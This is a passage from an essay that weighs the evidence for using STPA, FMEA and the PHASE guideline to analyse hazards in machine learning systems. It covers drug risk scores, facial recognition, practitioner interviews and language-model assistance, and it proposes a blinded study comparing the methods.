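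The researchers also claim that applying the methods at three stages created dialogue between separate teams, which would probably make the product safer. The study offers little support for that claim, since no product team did the analysis or changed a product because of it. It does show that a person with some training can use either method to produce plausible, specific concerns without knowing the details of the model.

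### Drug risk scores and face recognition

*Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, by Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, tests STPA on two kinds of system that already affect many people. One uses a machine learning model to produce a score meant to show how likely a patient is to misuse drugs. US doctors and pharmacists consult the score before they supply certain drugs, such as opioids. The researchers counted 27 such scoring programs among the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The other system is facial recognition for criminal investigations.

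States wanted the drug scores to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but the model's target was drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution of prescription drugs or their use for purposes the prescriber did not intend. A patient who is refused a prescription may turn to something more dangerous, so diversion could fall while deaths rise.

Jatho and colleagues report that they found this mismatch in the first steps of STPA, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial work to find it. But Jatho's team drew on some of that earlier research, so they may have known what to look for. They also note that overdose deaths rose nationally as states adopted the programs. This fits their concern, but it does not show that the scores caused any deaths, because many other things affect overdose rates.

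The analysis was more useful for tracing what happens after the model produces a score. In another researcher's tests of models built from similar data, only 11% of the patients with the top 1% of scores were true cases, and these made up 37% of all true cases. Out of 100,000 patients, such a model would flag 1,000 people, 890 of them wrongly, and miss about 190 true cases. These figures came from outside the STPA analysis, but the analysis led the team to ask how a doctor would respond to them. Doctors also receive a rating based on all their patients, so a cautious doctor might refuse an effective treatment to protect that rating.

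For facial recognition, the team drew one control structure for police use and another for development, with the algorithm at the bottom of both. They listed 21 hazardous states and 32 unsafe control actions. In one, the development team does not define measures of success that include social effects. It may then be satisfied with 99.9% accuracy, although a search covering New York City's 5.4 million adults would misidentify about 5,400 of them. The researchers acknowledge that such problems were already well known.

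The first team had five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. The second had four machine learning researchers and an STPA expert. Jatho and colleagues single out the sociologist's involvement as having "paid dividends" in both analyses, though they list no sociologist on the second team. They also warn that the team's expertise limits the results of an STPA much more than those of a conventional safety analysis.

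This makes it hard to tell how much the method contributed and how much the people did. A sociologist who talked to the developers for a few days might have raised many of the same concerns. Jatho and colleagues call STPA repeatable, but one team analyzed each system once, so they did not test whether a second team would reach similar results.

### Thirty first impressions

There is better evidence on whether people in the industry would want such an analysis. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were mainly researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. In the interviews, held between June and August 2022, the interviewer explained FMEA using the example of a car tire and STPA using the example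 of a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes and was followed by ten minutes of discussion.

The participants liked the structure of both methods. Their own assessments varied from project to project, and they often had to invent a process as they went. Several were already doing something like FMEA when they imagined how a product could go wrong, but they noticed that FMEA did not lead them to consider the product's users. They valued STPA because it starts from what stakeholders could lose and considers the model together with the other systems and people around it.

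They also named obstacles that no diagram would remove:

- Incentives: companies judge product teams by their launches, so a risk assessment can look like a delay. In some companies, teams could choose whether to have an ethics review at all.
- Time: one research manager described having a month to create a dataset for testing a product against misuse.
- Expertise: the people who understand a social risk are often outside the product team, and it takes time to find them and explain the product.
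- Authority: a team that finds a problem may be unable to make anyone fix it.

STPA seemed the harder of the two to introduce, because more people would have to learn unfamiliar concepts and work across teams. One product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". Participants were willing to explore STPA only after seeing concrete evidence of how it worked and what it delivered.

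These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, and a method that sounds sensible at first may prove tedious over months of use. The researchers also found their first candidates partly through their own professional networks. Only two of the participants were engineers, so the interviews provide little evidence about whether the people who build models would cooperate. Rismani and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Both studies found many of the same obstacles, including incentives and the pace of work.

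### PHASE in the classroom

PHASE is partly a response to the complaint about expertise. Rismani and colleagues taught its first version to students in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems and introduced it at workshops, including one at Stanford. They used the feedback to revise the guideline and write that the student pilot helped validate it.

A classroom pilot can show which instructions confuse beginners, but not whether the analysis makes a product safer, because students do not have to persuade a product manager to delay a launch and nobody builds the system they analyzed. The guideline also ends with loss scenarios, and the accompanying assignment leaves out writing safety requirements. An analysis starts to cost a company money at that step, so a pilot inside a company would be most informative there.

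The current version of PHASE includes templates and a worked example for people with no background in system safety. Its developers still expect users to understand the system they are analyzing and to be comfortable reasoning about control.

### Objections and replies

A control diagram shows orders and reports, so it does a poor job of capturing much of what happens in a company. For example, two people may reach a decision together, or a respected engineer with no formal authority may settle an argument. One ethicist in the interviews warned that the simplified stand-ins analysts choose for social phenomena will be insufficient. PHASE's developers accept that the method misses nuances such as collaborative decision-making and social influence.

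PHASE's sideways arrows can show that two people talk, but not which of them usually gets their way. The analyst can describe this influence in the loss scenarios, but only if someone tells them about it. For example, a scenario could say that a reviewer approved a dataset because a senior colleague had already praised it. The ethicist advised combining the analysis with expertise about its limitations, which is reasonable but adds work to an already demanding method.

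Results also depend on who does the analysis. An analyst can leave out the board of directors or a group of users without the diagram showing that anything is missing. PHASE's developers reply that listing the losses first lets other people see omissions and challenge them. They also recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists. FMEA has a similar weakness because its scores also depend on judgment.

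Comparing lists would do more than fill gaps, because the overlap gives a rough estimate of what everyone missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, a second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, so if it finds half of all hazards, the total is about 60:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

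Together the teams have found 50 different hazards, so the formula implies that about 10 are still missing. It assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious hazards, which makes the overlap too large, so the true number missing is probably higher than 10. Even a rough minimum would still be more than the published studies offer. The method would also require the teams to agree on when two differently worded entries describe the same hazard.

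Because of confidentiality, outsiders cannot draw an accurate control structure, and companies that have tried the method may not publish the results. Jatho and colleagues worked around the lack of inside information by using manuals, patents, legal requirements and government testimony, which they considered sufficient for their purposes. Such documents are more useful for learning how police or pharmacists should use a system than for learning which manager can overrule a developer. An insider can do the analysis without publishing the diagram, and an outside auditor can check it under a duty of secrecy. That would help the company, but it would not provide the public evidence the interviewees wanted.

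A finished analysis might also reassure people too much. A company could present 47 completed rows as proof that its product is safe, even if nobody has acted on any of them. But STPA produces requirements, and an unmet requirement is a reason for concern. Analysts are supposed to update the analysis when the system changes, so a manager who relies on it should ask for its date and a list of unmet requirements.

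Even a complete and current analysis leaves some questions open. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. FMEA or STPA might make it marginally safer, but neither can settle whether anyone should automate this judgment. In STPA's first step, critics can raise the question by naming a loss that no safeguard would prevent, but the company would still have to be willing to cancel the product.

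### Language models as assistants

Language models could reduce the time and expertise an analysis requires. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes that language models carry out parts of a modified STPA while people supervise the critical steps. It is a position paper that illustrates the idea with an example, so it does not measure how well the assistance works.

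A language model is well suited to the repetitive part of the third step, which is taking every control action through the same four categories. It can draft fifty candidate entries in a minute, but a person then has to check them, and checking a long list of plausible entries may take longer than writing a short one. Somebody also has to tell the model who at the company can stop a launch. A model trained on published literature will probably cover biased outputs better than late requirements, for the same reason that the literature was a poor check on the text-to-image study.

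Two runs of the same model are not independent, so both may miss the same hazards, and the large overlap between their lists would then make the analysis look nearly complete. A fair test would give the same documents to a team with a language model and a team without one, then compare the distinct hazards each team found and the hours each spent, including checking.

### Comparisons in older industries

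Researchers have compared the methods more directly on conventional software. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backward from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. The students analyzed train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system for avoiding aircraft collisions. They identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but beginners needed more time to apply it. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use.

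In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to a car's collision avoidance system and got broadly similar results.

Neither study tested which analysis better predicted accidents. Both also concern machines whose makers can specify the correct behavior fairly precisely, such as a train door that must not open between stations, whereas nobody can write an equally complete specification for a chatbot. The student experiment is still better designed than the AI studies in one respect, because its many analysts made it possible to separate the effect of the method from one person's talent. The developers of DeepSTPA, by comparison, rated their own method.

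### A study that would settle it

A convincing test would have independent teams analyze the same AI developer before anyone knows what will go wrong there. Some teams would use STPA, some would use FMEA, and some would discuss the risks without a formal method. The last group matters because intelligent people with access to a company's staff will find some hazards even without one. Each team would have the same documents, interviews and amount of time, and a similar mix of expertise, including someone with a sociologist's skills.

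The teams would hand dated reports to a third party, who would keep them sealed for a year. Judges who did not know which method a team had used would then compare the reports with the company's incidents. They would need a strict rule for what counts as a correct prediction, since "communication may fail" fits almost any accident. A prediction might count only if it named the decision, the people who would make it and the information they would lack. An example that would have qualified, if made before June 2026, is "On-call staff see an alert from a cybersecurity test and let the test continue because attacks are expected there."

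Sealing the reports creates an ethical problem, because a team may discover a danger that the company could fix. The third party should pass on urgent warnings at once. An independent engineer could then check whether the hazard was real, and the judges would credit the team for it even though no accident followed.

The study would also have to be large. Suppose the company has 20 incidents in the year. The STPA and FMEA teams both predict the same five, only the STPA team predicts another seven, only the FMEA team predicts another three, and neither predicts the remaining five. The STPA team has predicted 12 incidents and the FMEA team 8, but only the ten that one team predicted and the other missed help show which method is better. If the methods were equally good, those ten would split at least as unevenly as seven to three about a third of the time. With 100 incidents in the same proportions,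 the split would be 35 to 15, and the chance of one at least that uneven would be under 1%.

Few companies have 100 serious incidents in a year, and one that did would probably not let researchers study it. The study could include several developers and also count smaller events, such as withdrawn datasets, reversed updates and alerts that staff wrongly dismissed. Companies already record many of these, but persuading them to let outsiders read the records and publish the score would be harder.
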